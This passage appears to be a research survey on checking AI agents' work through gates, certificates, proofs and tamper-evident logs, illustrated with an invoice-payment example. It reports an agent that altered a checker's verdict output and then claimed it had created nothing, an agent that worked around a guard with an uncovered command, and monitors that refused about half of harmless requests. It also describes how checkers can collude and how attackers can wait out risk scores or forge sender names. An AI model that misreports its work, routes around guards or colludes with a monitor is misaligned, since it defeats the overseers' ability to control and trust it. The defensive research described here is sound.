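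*PRIME* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026) suggests how much such a program can add. In its experiment, agents checked public records against written requirements, for example to decide whether a report of a software flaw was ready for investigation. An agent given the requirements still reported unjustified conclusions on 26.7 percent of 480 tasks. PRIME fixes in advance which check results can justify which conclusion, and a separate program records the results and rejects any conclusion they don't support. It reported no unjustified conclusions, though its guarantee covers only what follows from its rules and recorded results.

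### What an objection may do

The line about objections in the pseudocode can follow one of three rules. All three meet the condition on the gate, because the line can only refuse or hold a payment. The rules differ in how many errors of meaning they stop and how much damage one hostile auditor can do.

| Rule | Errors of meaning it can stop | What one hostile auditor can do by objecting |
|---|---|---|
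| Ignore objections | None | Nothing |
| Any objection blocks | Any that at least one auditor notices | Stop every payment |
| Objections with checkable evidence block; a person decides the rest | Those that an auditor can document or a person confirms | Delay every payment and take up staff time |

Ignoring objections is less risky if fixed checks catch most errors. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) reports a pilot that measured separately what fixed checks and AI judges contributed when an agent answered questions that required several searches. The fixed checks produced eight of the nine corrections, but the pilot had only 47 runs, and the judges were the same model that had done the work. Afoud and Wu warn that a fixed check passes any error that its rule does not cover, such as the 4,000-dollar draft for a 3,200-dollar invoice. Any auditor that reads both documents could catch that error,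 and a company that ignored the objection would overpay by 800 dollars.

Blocking a payment whenever any auditor objects catches the most bad invoices, but false alarms add up. If three auditors each wrongly object to 5 percent of good invoices, independently of one another, the gate blocks about 14 percent of good invoices. Real auditors can be much worse, like the monitors in Hu's experiment that refused about half or more of the harmless requests. A crash can also block a good invoice if the system counts it as an objection. *Viva La Vida* (2026), a study of agents that search for mathematical proofs, attributes a failure of its verification to treating errors as refusals while requiring unanimous approval.

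More auditors do not necessarily make an objection more credible. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a search for software flaws in which more than 80 agents, including reviewers told to attack the finding, agreed that the encryption library OpenSSL had a particular weakness. A single practical test showed that the weakness did not exist. One objection with evidence that the gate can test is therefore worth more than many without it.

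Suppose half the chairs arrive, the supplier bills 2,000 dollars and the company pays. The invoice then arrives again. The order still has 2,000 dollars unpaid, so the duplicate passes the gate's checks. An auditor that recognises the duplicate can attach the record of the earlier payment, which gives the gate grounds to refuse.

Other objections have no such proof. An auditor might say that 200 dollars is a suspicious price for a chair, or that the supplier's writing style has changed. Under the third rule, the gate holds these payments for an employee to decide. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (Millstone, Akidau and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that limits such decisions and stands between agents and a company's tools. The owner of the data sets the maximum permission, and every other policy can only narrow it. A held request waits where the agent cannot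 reach it. Whoever approves it can release only that request, and cannot rewrite it or overrule a refusal by the owner.

Millstone and colleagues also measured how strict limits affect the work agents complete, although their test did not include long-term human approvals. In 3,621 trials with four models, the share of runs with a forbidden disclosure or action fell from 57.6 to 0.2 percent in the main comparison, while the share of requests that agents fulfilled fell from 79.1 to 60.9 percent. The share of runs that were both useful and safe rose by about 22 points, so part of the drop in fulfilled requests came from runs that had also included a forbidden disclosure or action.

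Human attention is the weak point of the third rule. If the company receives 200 invoices a week and each review takes six minutes, an auditor that objects to every invoice creates 20 hours of review work a week. *Refute-or-Promote* reports that the software project curl closed its reward programme for security reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent. People who see too many alarms may also start approving without looking, which *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) gives as an argument against asking a person to approve every action.

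A second AI can reduce the load. In *Guiding AI Agents to Generate Conjectures by Encoding How Theorems Build* (2026), an agent from a different model family examines every serious objection to a proposed piece of mathematics. It has a budget of two dollars and 40 steps to decide whether the objection stands, should be rated less severe, or is mistaken, and it can report that it could not check. If the invoice team used such a reviewer to dismiss objections, a dishonest reviewer could let through errors that an honest auditor had caught, but it could not release a payment that failed the structural test.

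For invoices, the third rule is usually the best choice, because a supplier can wait a day and the company already has staff who understand its purchases. Blocking on any objection makes more sense for rare, irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of an archive. Whichever rule applies, the gate should attach an objection to the invoice, not just to one draft. *Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) makes the general point that a veto stops only the path it covers. If the objection covered only one draft, the proposer could change the amount by a cent and try again.

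### LoopHarness and the colluding checker

The formal condition guarantees that no payment fails the structural test, but payments that pass it can still be wrong. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) puts a limit on both kinds of harm in a system called LoopHarness, which supervises agents that work unattended in repeated rounds. In each round, an agent finds tasks, carries them out, stores what it learned and decides whether to continue. Some of its actions are irreversible, such as transferring money or deleting a record.

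LoopHarness uses four entries in the runtime's record to decide whether an irreversible action was authorized. The action must have a valid permission token, fall within the scope the operator declared, come from a task whose source had the authority to request it, and be covered by the terms of the goal. The test does not use any model's judgment. It only approximates what the operator wants, so it accepts some unauthorized actions, which are called hidden. Unauthorized actions that it rejects are called visible.

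Other safeguards try to stop bad actions before they happen, while the theorem gives a bound on how many get through. The bound relies on two mechanisms. A counter goes up with every visible violation, and LoopHarness stops the agent when the counter reaches a budget, B. An arbiter, which combines fixed rules with an AI checker, examines each round and can also stop the agent.

Wu and colleagues make three assumptions. Every irreversible action passes through one point that counts it, and at most m of them can happen in a round or between two readings of the counter. The counter never goes down, even after a restart. Finally, whenever a round contains a hidden violation, the arbiter detects it with a probability of at least δ, whatever happened earlier, and a detection stops the agent. The expected number of unauthorized irreversible actions is then at most

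> B + m − 1 + m/δ

Suppose B = 3, m = 4 and δ = 0.5. The part before m/δ limits the visible violations. LoopHarness stops the agent when it reads a count of 3 or more, so the last reading that let the agent continue was at most 2. At most 4 more actions can happen before the next reading, so there can be at most 2 + 4 = 6 visible violations.

The term m/δ limits the expected number of hidden violations. If the arbiter catches a bad round at least half the time, there are at most two such rounds on average, counting the one in which the arbiter catches the agent. Each round has up to 4 actions, so the limit on expected hidden violations is 8, and the limit on the expected total is 6 + 8 = 14. Neither limit depends on how many rounds the agent runs. Because 8 limits only the average, the theorem still allows, with these numbers, a chance of up to one in eight that 16 or more hidden violations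 occur.

The limit of 6 holds even if the checker colludes with the agent. The counter depends on the token, the scope, the source and the terms of the goal, which the runtime recorded and a lying checker can't change. But only the arbiter can detect hidden violations, and the limit on their expected number rises from 8 to 40 if δ falls from 0.5 to 0.1. If the checker's collusion reduces δ to zero, there is no limit.

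The invoice gate allows no visible violations because it runs its test before each payment. LoopHarness allows a few because it counts violations after they happen and reads the counter between tasks. Hidden violations, which fall within the scope the operator declared but outside what the operator intended, can still occur in both systems. For example, the invoice rules permit payment for any order in the records, including one that an employee placed for chairs at home. If the company required the department head's signature on every order, a payment without it would become a visible violation and the gate would refuse it.

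Wu and colleagues conclude that the operator, not the attacker, controls the size of this gap. The operator does control the rules, but the attacker still chooses which actions to try and can aim for whatever the rules leave open. Closing the gap completely would take a full statement of what the operator wants, which Wu and colleagues do not claim to provide.

They tested LoopHarness on 200 harmless tasks from Agent-SafetyBench, a set of simulated agent tasks. Five kinds of attack gave 1,000 attacked runs for each version of the system, each paired with a matching run without the attack. No attack used suspicious wording or a strange destination. In one, a task that the system had rejected came back with an authorization older than the rejection. In another, a task that the agent had already completed came back.

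Attacks succeeded in 0.1 percent of runs with LoopHarness and in 88.4 to 97.6 percent with the five simpler systems, which included one with no safeguards and one whose safeguards reset every round. In the clean runs, agents completed 96.9 percent of the target tasks with LoopHarness, compared with 97.4 percent without safeguards.

The researchers then replaced the arbiter's independent checker with the model that did the agent's work. Attack success stayed at 0.1 percent, but completion of the clean tasks fell from 96.9 to 92.9 percent. The system lost 43 completions and gained three. In 42 of the 43 losses, the arbiter stopped the run before the agent reached the task. The change therefore reduced liveness but not safety. It was also a mild form of collusion, since the checker shared the agent's model but had no instruction to help an attacker. One kind of attack succeeded 97.5 percent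 of the time when the researchers removed the whole arbiter, but not when they replaced only its model, so the arbiter's fixed rules probably stopped those attacks.

The low attack rate was measured under narrow conditions. Wu and colleagues ran each test with one random seed and one assignment of models to roles. The attacks broke rules that LoopHarness itself defines, and each kind targeted a particular component. The 200 tasks included some from the set on which the researchers had tuned the system. In a separate test on held-out tasks with a different set of attacks, the attack success rate over ten rounds was 6.2 percent for safeguards that restarted each round and zero for LoopHarness, a much smaller difference. The limit on hidden violations depends on δ, which is still unknown because none of the tests measured it.

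Another experiment shows why the gate's records should cover earlier rounds. An early warning raised a risk score to 0.8, and the system blocked a sensitive task while the score was at least 0.5. In one version, the score fell by 30 percent with each quiet round. After one, it was 0.56 and every attack failed, but after two it was 0.39 and 97 percent of attacks succeeded, so an attacker only had to wait. LoopHarness prevents this by keeping the score from falling once the agent's work has broken one of the fixed rules.

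The permanent score gives attackers another opening, much like the rule that any objection blocks. When attackers tried only to trigger the score, LoopHarness never completed the full set of tasks in any run, while the system whose safeguards restarted each round did so in every run. Wu and colleagues recommend allowing warnings to be cleared, but only with proof of authority and only for the work in question. For the invoice team, an employee with the right key could then clear a false alarm about one supplier while a warning about another stayed in force.

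## Requiring evidence that a program can check

The chair gate settles every question by looking up records and comparing them, but some claims take more work to check. Suppose a furniture supplier asks for a single payment of 61,347.20 dollars and doesn't say which of its 40 unpaid invoices the sum covers. Trying every combination would require computing about a trillion totals. But if the proposer names 17 invoices, the gate only has to add 17 amounts. It doesn't matter whether the proposer found them by a clever search or a lucky guess.

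The list of 17 invoices is a certificate, which is evidence that accompanies a claim and that a small program can check even if the evidence's author is dishonest. Finding an answer may be hard even when checking it is easy, so the untrusted agents can do the searching while the gate stays small. The gate also stays sound, meaning that whatever it accepts satisfies its specification, the written rule it enforces. But the certificate proves only what the gate checks. Another set of invoices might add up to the same total, and the supplier might have meant that set.

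### Programs and answers that come with proofs

Operating systems face a similar problem when a user wants to run a program inside the kernel, the part that controls the whole machine. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, tested a solution on packet filters, small programs that pick out network messages. Each filter came with a formal proof that it obeyed the kernel's safety rules. The kernel checked the proof once, in 1 to 3 milliseconds, and then ran the filter at full speed with no further checks. The main practical difficulty was producing the proofs.

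A year later, Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* set out the method in detail. The consumer, who will run the program, publishes a safety policy. A fixed procedure turns the policy and the program's instructions into a logical formula that can be proved only if the program is safe. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the program. The consumer then recomputes the formula from the received program and checks that the proof proves it. Recomputing the formula prevents a dishonest producer from sending a harmful program with a valid proof about a harmless one.

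Tampering with the program or the proof usually makes the check fail. If the check still succeeds, the altered program is safe too. Necula considered a signature weaker evidence because it depends on a person's authority, and even trusted people make mistakes or act maliciously.

The same idea works for a single answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) describes programs that return each answer with a witness that a separate checker uses to confirm the answer is correct. One example is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that no two connected points share a group. The invoice company would face this problem if it split its auditors into two panels and wanted no two auditors on a panel to share a model, a data source or a vendor.

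If a split exists, it serves as the witness, and the checker confirms that each conflicting pair is on different panels. If no split exists, the witness is a loop with an odd number of conflicts. For example, A and B share a model, B and C share a data source, and C and A share a vendor. Panel assignments would have to alternate around the loop, which is impossible with an odd number of steps. The checker confirms that each conflict is real, that the loop closes and that its length is odd. A user has to understand why such a loop rules out a split, but not why there is always such a loop when a split is impossible.

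McConnell and colleagues point out that a checker is usually much simpler than the program it checks, so a formal proof of the checker may be feasible when a proof of the whole program is not. They knew of more than a hundred certifying algorithms, although many problems still had none.

### A refutation, step by step

Negative answers need certificates most. An auditor that calls an invoice a duplicate can produce the earlier payment, but one that says a set of rules can never be satisfied has no such record. Philipp raises this problem for solvers, programs that look for a way to make a list of logical conditions true. Anybody can test a solution that a solver finds, but if the solver reports that none exists, there is nothing to inspect unless it also supplies a proof.

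Philipp's smallest example has four conditions, which can be read as a badly written approval policy. Here x means that the first manager approves a payment, and y means that the second does. The symbol ∨ means "or", and ¬ means "not".

1. x ∨ y: at least one manager approves.
2. x ∨ ¬y: the second approves only if the first does.
3. ¬x ∨ y: the first approves only if the second does.
4. ¬x ∨ ¬y: they do not both approve.

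The certificate proves in two steps that no payment can meet all four conditions. Each step adds a conclusion to the list, with a hint that specifies which earlier conditions to use and in what order.

| Step | Conclusion | Hint | What the checker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | x | 1, 2 | It assumes that x is false. Condition 1 then makes y true. Condition 2 needs x true or y false, so it fails, and x must be true. |
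| 6 | Contradiction | 5, 3, 4 | Condition 5 makes x true. Condition 3 then makes y true. Condition 4 needs one of them to be false, so it fails. |

Every condition in a hint except the last must leave exactly one possibility open, which the checker then fixes as true. The last condition must leave none. The checker never searches or guesses. Without condition 4, both managers could approve, so there would be no contradiction and the checker would reject step 6.

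Anyone could try all four combinations of x and y by hand, but with 100 managers the number of combinations has 31 digits. The certificates also get longer, and Philipp's largest is 4.6 gigabytes, but the checker only repeats the same simple operation.

Even a checker this simple can be wrong. Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with the proof checker drat-trim, accepts a final contradiction with no hints, so it can approve a "proof" that consistent rules contradict each other. The solver Sundance had a different fault. It ignored commands to withdraw conditions, so it could produce a valid proof that the withdrawn and current conditions together were contradictory when the current ones alone were consistent. A gate should therefore generate the claim from its own records and accept only a proof of that claim.

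### Kinds of evidence, from weakest to strongest

Most claims about invoices can't be fully proved, but many can be backed by stronger evidence than an agent's word. The table orders five kinds of evidence by how much they rule out.

| Evidence | Invoice example | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Well-formed fields | The amount is a positive number and the account number has the right length. | The agent may have invented both. |
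| Citations that resolve to a source | The order and delivery note named in the draft exist. | They may not support the payment. |
| Recomputed figures | The gate multiplies 20 chairs by 200 dollars and gets 4,000. | The quantity or price in the records may be false. |
| Re-run tests | The gate runs a new invoice-reading program on 500 old invoices and compares the amounts with the known ones. | The program may fail on other invoices. |
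| Formal proofs | A proof shows that no sequence of drafts can exceed an order's total. | The proven rule may not be what the company needs. |

This ranking is only a rough guide, since a proof of an unimportant claim is less useful than a good test of an important one. A gate can also combine kinds of evidence, as the chair gate does when it finds the order and then recomputes the balance.

In *VERITYGATE*, Gupta (2026) tested how well checked citations work for explanations of credit card recommendations. A conventional program chose the cards and a language model explained the choice. Along with its prose, the model had to list the evidence, names and numbers behind each claim. Four fixed checks then required that the evidence exist, that the names and the numbers appear in the program's output, and that each type of claim cite the right type of evidence.

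Even when the models had the full evidence, the checks rejected 80.3 percent of GPT-4o-mini's claims and 47.9 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Gupta warns that these are not rates of false statements, since a true claim can cite the wrong evidence. After one round of corrections, all 841 of Sonnet's remaining failures involved the wrong type of evidence. An agent on an invoice team would make the same kind of error if it cited a real purchase order as proof of delivery.

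Gupta also acknowledges that the checks cover only the lists, so a card or number that the model mentions in its prose but leaves off the list goes unchecked. Unchecked prose cannot affect a payment if the gate pays using only the draft's fields. But an employee deciding on a held payment may believe the agent's explanation, so the company should display the checked fields separately from it.

A system can go further and require a proof that connects each figure to its source. In *Evidence-Grounded Verified Agentic Reasoning* (Ren, 2026), a model answers questions about tables. Ordinary software fetches the values and records where they came from. The model then writes a derivation of its answer, and Lean, a program that checks formal proofs, accepts the derivation only if it starts from those recorded values. Otherwise the system declines to answer. An auditor that says the price of chairs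 has risen by 25 percent would have to derive this from the old price of $160 and the new price of $200.

With formal versions of the questions prepared in advance, this system answered all 120 correctly, while the same model with the same tools but no proofs answered 114 correctly. When the models translated the questions themselves, Claude Sonnet mistranslated 3.3 percent and Claude Opus 1.7 percent. Lean can't catch these errors, because the proof is valid for the question as the model translated it.

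### Tests that must run before an agent is done

A test is good evidence only if something other than the agent confirms that it ran. *Goal-Autopilot* (Deng, 2026) applies this rule to agents that work unsupervised for long periods. A language model first turns the goal into a plan with a runnable check for each stage. The system moves to the next stage only after the current check has run and passed, and it reports the job as done only after every stage has passed.

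Because a model writes the plan, the checks may be wrong. In early trials, one goal asked for a file called hello.py, but the plan checked for hellopy.py. Another goal listed five kinds of dangerous input that a program had to reject, but the plan reduced them to a single check. The agent passed these checks and reported success.

Deng therefore added a 61-line script that audits the plan without using a model. It mainly compares words. Every file name in the goal must appear in the plan's checks, and if the goal mentions tests or inputs to reject, the checks must mention them too. The script caught all three false successes from the early trials. In the invoice team, a similar script could reject a plan that never mentions delivery notes when the goal does, but it would still pass a plan that contains the right words and checks the wrong thing.

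The main experiment used this script and then a second audit by a language model. Across 1,050 runs of programming tasks, Goal-Autopilot falsely reported success in 0.95 percent, compared with 25.05 percent for StateFlow, a similar system that doesn't require the checks to pass. Much of the difference came from Goal-Autopilot claiming success less often. It stalled in 928 runs, and the audits stopped 866 of these before the agent had done anything.

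A fairer comparison counts only the runs that ended in a claim of success. Of Goal-Autopilot's roughly 90 claims, 10 were false (about 11%), compared with 263 of StateFlow's 556 (47%). So the checks did make a claim of success more believable. But in the 750 runs on real software projects, Goal-Autopilot solved none of the tasks, and all five of its claims of success were false.

### A gate that only checks proofs

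*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) applies Necula's idea to every action an agent takes. The parties first agree on a contract in a formal language. The agent then works inside an Airlock, a program that controls all of the agent's tools. For each action, the agent must supply a proof that the contract will still hold, and the Airlock performs the action only if the proof is correct.

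In the paper's example, a family hires a travel agency's agent. The contract limits spending to 2,000 euros including fees, allows only hotels rated at least 7, and lets the agent send the passport only to the consulate. The agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission, but it can't prove that the hotel has the required rating, so the Airlock blocks the booking. Later, a planted email tells the agent to send the passport to another address, and the Airlock blocks that too. The Airlock only checks whether the proof is valid, so it detects neither the conflict of interest nor the attack.

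The Airlock writes the statement that the agent must prove. In simplified form, with C for the contract's conditions, it reads:

> For every situation s that meets C and fits what the agent can see, C holds in every situation s′ that the action could lead to from s.

Suppose the invoice company limits the cost of an office move to 10,000 dollars, has spent 8,200, and knows that the bank charges at most 40 dollars per payment. A payment of 1,500 brings the total to at most 9,740, so the agent can prove that the limit holds. A payment of 1,800 could bring it to 10,040, so no valid proof exists. The agent must also prove that the action has at least one possible outcome in the Airlock's description of the tool. Otherwise, an action missing from that description would pass, because any statement about all of an action's outcomes is true when it has none.

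The Airlock differs from a policy engine, which decides by itself whether a rule permits an action. A policy engine can enforce only rules that it can evaluate immediately, and the rules' author has to work out in advance which actions are safe in which situations. For a self-driving car, it is easy to say that the car must not crash, but hard to list every situation in which braking would cause a crash. With the Airlock, the author writes down what must stay true and how the tools behave, and the agent has to show that its chosen action is safe. The company could therefore set a budget for the office move without setting a limit for each payment.

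The chair gate is a policy engine, which is the better design for a few comparisons because the gate can do the arithmetic faster than an agent can write a proof. Proofs become worthwhile when safety depends on many possible outcomes, but they still depend on an accurate description of the tools. If the bank can charge 60 dollars instead of 40, the proof for the office move no longer guarantees anything. Some conditions need a judgement, such as how good a hotel is. The contract then names an expert, for instance a particular model with a fixed prompt, and treats its verdict as true. A proof can show that the expert gave the hotel an 8, but not that the rating is right.

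Sometimes the gate should not see the data behind a claim. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (Gabbay, 2026) proposes turning a rule into arithmetic, with zero for true and any positive number for false. The condition that an amount equals a balance becomes (amount − balance)², which is zero only if they match. If two conditions must both hold, the method adds their values, and if either is enough, it multiplies them. A cryptographic proof can then show that the result is zero without revealing the amounts. Gabbay gives the mathematics but leaves much of the practical design open.

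### The verification farm

Philipp's verification farm, a system with two checkers described in November 2026, takes these ideas furthest. AI agents, mostly running on Claude Opus 5.5, wrote all of its programs and proofs, and no person reviewed them. The farm is meant to certify the answers of solvers, which engineers use to show, for example, that no attack on a security protocol exists. In tests, Philipp found that some solvers, including the widely used z3, wrongly reported that a problem had no solution.

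For each kind of certificate, agents first write a specification that defines when the checker may accept. A person checks whether it expresses what they intended, and other agents search for counterexamples. The farm then freezes the specification. An agent that finds it unworkable may report the problem with evidence but may not edit the specification. Otherwise, an agent that can't prove a program correct could weaken the definition of "correct".

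Agents next build two checkers and prove that each follows the specification. One comes from Isabelle, a proof assistant with a small core that checks every proof step. The other is a faster Rust program, which agents verify with a tool called Verus. On the largest proof for one format, the Rust checker was 30 to 45 times faster. When both run, a false certificate gets through only if both accept it. The checkers are not fully independent, because the agents who write the second read the specification and proofs of the first, and nearly all the agents use the same model. One format, for certain calculations with bits and decimal numbers, has only one checker.

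The manifest of what users must still trust lists every place where the verifier accepts a step without proof, and a tool checks these entries against the code and reports any difference. The agents wrote about 132,000 lines of Isabelle and Rust, and people have to review about 5,000 lines of specifications. The manifest also lists several thousand lines of unverified code that reads input files. No person read that code, and the agents' tests of it were weak in at least one place. When a reviewer planted 18 errors in one of these programs, the original tests missed 15, including one that replaced "greater than" with "greater than or equal to". Agents then added 101 tests, which catch all 18 errors.

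This design was circular, because Verus relies on z3, one of the solvers that the farm was built not to trust. Philipp's agents changed z3 so that it supplies a certificate whenever it reports that no solution exists. They then had the farm check every such answer used to verify the Rust checkers and 17 smaller example programs. The farm certified all 3,726 answers, 3,710 with both checkers and 16 with only one.

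For each query, another program, the validator, confirmed that Verus had correctly translated its last internal form into the solver's language. Verus's earlier translation steps remain on the manifest. The examples also came from the farm itself, and agents wrote some of them to find out which features the certificates would need. The perfect score therefore shows that the method can cover a real verifier's queries, but does not predict how well the method would work on other people's programs.

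The validator was the part that came closest to failing. Its specification went through six reviews before the farm froze it, and four of them found faults, although the validator reported complete success every time. In the fourth, a reviewer wrote a file containing a specially constructed name. The validator and the checker split this name differently, so they approved two different readings of the same text. The farm then reported a false proof as both validated and certified.

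Philipp's agents fixed this by making both programs read text the same way, and found no difference when they compared the two on two million random or altered inputs. The invoice team could have the same fault if one program read "4.000" as four thousand dollars and another read it as four, because each would give the right answer about a different amount.

### The attack on the farm

Philipp also tested whether the farm would catch deliberate cheating. The first plan was to have AI agents invent attacks, but their safety guardrails made them refuse or stop. One agent had already changed the code that prints the verdict, but claimed in its final report that it had created nothing. Philipp then switched to a fixed list of planted defects.

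| Planted defect | Number | Passed before repairs |
|---|---|---|
| False proof | 5 | 0 |
| Faulty translation for the solver | 39 | 0 |
| Change to a frozen specification | 3 | 2 |
| Hidden instruction to skip part of a proof | 4 | 2 |
| Test that can't fail | 7 | 7 |
| Change to how the checker reports its verdict | 3 | 3 |

The verified checkers and the validator stopped all 44 defects aimed at them, but the tools that enforce the farm's working rules let through 14 of 17. One of these tools searched for forbidden instructions line by line, so an agent could hide one by splitting it across two lines. No tool checked for empty tests or tests that compared a file with itself. The validator had worked well whenever it ran, but agents ran it only because their instructions required it, and it had always left out one of the three Rust checkers.

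The change to the printed verdict made the checker print "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected when a certain setting was on. The checker still sent other programs the correct rejection code, so the change would have misled only a person reading the screen. The checker's formal proof covered the decision but not the lines that print it. Similarly, the invoice team's gate could correctly refuse a payment while faulty code still passed it to the bank.

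After repairs, the farm stopped every defect on the list. But the repairs targeted that same list, so the second run is weak evidence of how the farm would handle attacks that nobody has thought of. The protective tools still run under the agents' own user account, so an agent could write a short program to change a protected file and then update the fingerprint meant to reveal the change. To fix this, the protections would have to move out of the agents' reach, which Philipp leaves for future work.

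This could easily happen without any bad intent. While one agent was tidying up after the test, a guard blocked it from deleting a leftover code branch, so the agent tried a different command that the guard did not cover. A separate permission system stopped the second attempt.

### What checkable evidence costs

The specification is the largest part of the work that agents can't fully take over. They can draft it, but a person has to decide whether it is the right rule. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest reusing reviewed templates for common actions such as payments and bookings, and having an agent look for absurd outcomes that a draft contract would allow, such as a trip whose flight and hotel both meet the conditions but fall on different dates.

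Finding proofs can also take a lot of time and computation. No general method can settle every statement that a contract might require an agent to prove, and a proof that arrives after the situation has changed may be useless. Ciliberto and colleagues let the agent prove that an action will remain safe for a limited time, which gives the Airlock time to check the proof. They have not yet measured how often agents find such proofs or how much time and computation the search takes.

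Checking usually takes less time, though not always a negligible amount. Certifying and validating all 3,726 queries took 1,345 seconds on Philipp's laptop, about as long as Verus had needed to verify the programs. The ratio varied widely, and for one of the three Rust checkers, certifying and validating took seven times as long as the original verification. The invoice team's checks, which involve adding a few numbers and looking up an order, would take a fraction of a second.

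Checkers sometimes reject correct work, and this is the drawback users notice most. Gupta's checker compared numbers as text, so it rejected "2400.0" where the records had "2400.00". Deng's audits blocked 7 of 35 runs in a small trial even though the agent would have produced a correct result. In Gabbay's scheme, a certificate for 2² = 4 fails if it leaves out the step 2¹ = 2 on which it depends. Philipp's specification for the refutation checker permits such failures, because it requires every accepted proof to be valid but doesn't require the checker to accept every valid proof. A saboteur could therefore build in a hidden trigger that makes the checker reject valid proofs.

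A gate can prevent some refusals by converting amounts to a standard form before comparing them. It can also give the agent the reason for a refusal so that the agent can try again. But the agent may drop a claim instead of supplying better evidence for it. When Gupta returned rejected claims to Claude Sonnet with the reasons, the share that passed rose from 52.1 to 54.3 percent, but the number of verified claims per explanation fell from 7.15 to 6.67 because the model had dropped some claims. An invoice agent might likewise drop a discount that it could not document, and the company would then pay the full price.

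## Tying records and permissions to the agents behind them

Every test the gate runs relies on records, so a thief who can edit them doesn't need to fool an auditor. For example, the thief can make the company pay twice by deleting the record of the first payment.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, this duty starts in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that the article does not prescribe cryptographic protection against tampering, so designers have to add it themselves. A thorough design takes four steps.

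### Four steps to a secure record

The first step is to have the runtime, rather than the agents, write the record. When the proposer produces a draft, the runtime saves an exact copy and notes which agent it came from. An agent that kept its own record could leave out a draft or describe one it never sent. In *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, agents neither hold the signing key nor fill in any of the signed fields.

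Next, each entry carries a hash of the entry before it. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data. The same data always gives the same hash, any change gives a different one, and with a modern method nobody knows how to find two texts that share a hash. The table shows three entries from the chair order, with short invented hashes in place of real ones, which have dozens of characters.

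| Entry | Content | Hash of the previous entry | Own hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Order for 20 chairs, 4,000 dollars | none | 7c1e |
| 2 | Payment of 2,000 dollars released on this order | 7c1e | b204 |
| 3 | Clerk's delivery note for the last ten chairs | b204 | 93af |

Suppose a dishonest employee changes the payment in entry 2 from 2,000 dollars to 200. The gate would calculate that 3,800 dollars remain unpaid. But the altered entry has a new hash, e61d, while entry 3 still contains the old hash, b204. A program that recomputes the hashes from the start finds this mismatch. It would also find one if the employee had deleted or moved entry 2.

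The employee can hide the change by writing e61d into entry 3. That changes entry 3's hash from 93af to 0fa8, but no later entry refers to that hash, so the chain is consistent again. In a longer log, the employee would have to recompute every later entry, which takes a computer very little time.

Signatures prevent this repair. The runtime signs each entry with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An employee without the secret key cannot sign the altered entries. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* compares designs and shows that both hashes and signatures are needed. With hashes alone, every forged history on its list of attacks goes undetected, because the attacker can recompute the hashes. If each record is signed separately and there are no hashes, an attacker can remove a record from the middle, because the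 remaining signatures are still valid.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) ranks records by integrity on a four-level scale, from unprotected logs through append-only logs and unsigned chains to signed chains at the top. It also reports that a system that checked every tool call against a policy and recorded it in a signed chain added little delay, a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call.

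An administrator with the runtime's key could still alter entry 2 and sign the whole chain again, or drop the newest entries and leave a shorter chain that is valid. The last step is therefore to send the latest hash to an outside party at regular intervals. If the company's accountants received 93af on Monday, every later version of the log must contain an entry with that hash, and the rebuilt chain does not. The accountants need only the hash, so the invoices stay private. Kodathala (2026), whose *aiAuthZ* describes a gateway that checks agents' tool calls, acknowledges that only an outside copy would reveal a rewrite of the gateway's entire log.

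*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) stores such hashes on a blockchain and suggests timestamping services and public logs as alternatives. It warns that a log the operator controls still requires people to trust the operator. An outside copy of the hash protects only the entries made before it, so a company that sends the hash once a day leaves up to a day of entries open to change.

None of these steps reveals an event that was never logged. To find such gaps, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* requires comparing the log with a second record that the agent does not write and in which every relevant action must appear. The invoice team can use its bank statement. If the statement shows a transfer that the log lacks, the log is incomplete. A log entry with no matching transfer describes a payment the bank never made.

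### False names in a genuine record

A chain preserves whatever the runtime wrote, including a false name. Alzahrani and Alaskar (2026), in *Can the Audit Trail Be Trusted?*, found this kind of error in Connexin, a system they had built for teams of agents in clinical research. Each agent ran in an isolated container. All messages went through a relay, a program that checked whether the sender was allowed to send that kind of message to that receiver and then logged its decision. Connexin had passed its own tests of whether it worked as designed.

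The researchers then gave an attacker full control of one agent, the worker, and ran twelve attacks 100 times each. The original system had no credentials, so one attack, sending a message without them, did not apply. The relay and the isolated networks stopped all 500 attempts to reach other agents directly or break the routing rules. The other six attacks succeeded in all 600 attempts. The worker posed as another agent, resent old messages, read another agent's mailbox, marked that agent's messages as handled, read the log and connected to the internet.

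The relay took the sender's name from the message, so the log listed all 100 of the worker's forged messages as the reviewer's, and investigators would have blamed the reviewer. Reading another agent's mailbox left no log entry. In the invoice team, one hijacked auditor could use the same weakness to file all three reports, and the log would show three auditors in agreement.

The repair changed about 80 lines of the relay's code. Each agent received its own secret credential, which the relay used to identify the sender. The relay also rejected repeated messages, let agents read only their own mailboxes and blocked their access to the log. A change to the networks removed the route to the internet. All 1,200 attempts then failed. When the worker used its credential to impersonate the reviewer, the log showed the worker's real identity beside the name it had claimed. The changes added about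 0.23 milliseconds per message.

The test favoured the repair, since the researchers had designed the repair around the same attacks. The attacker was a fixed script with no language model, and the system had only two agents. The credentials protect only against other agents, and someone who could read the relay's traffic could copy one.

### Permission for one task at a time

After identifying the agent that sent a request, a system must still check whether the agent is allowed to make it. Many systems do this with a token, a signed permission that the agent presents with its request. If a token let the proposer pay suppliers in general, a thief who copied it could make any number of payments. A safer token covers one task, expires soon and contains a random number that the gate accepts only once. For the second half of the chairs, it would permit one payment of 2,000 dollars to the registered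 account. A thief could use it only to make that payment, which the company wanted anyway, and could not use it at all once the payment had been made.

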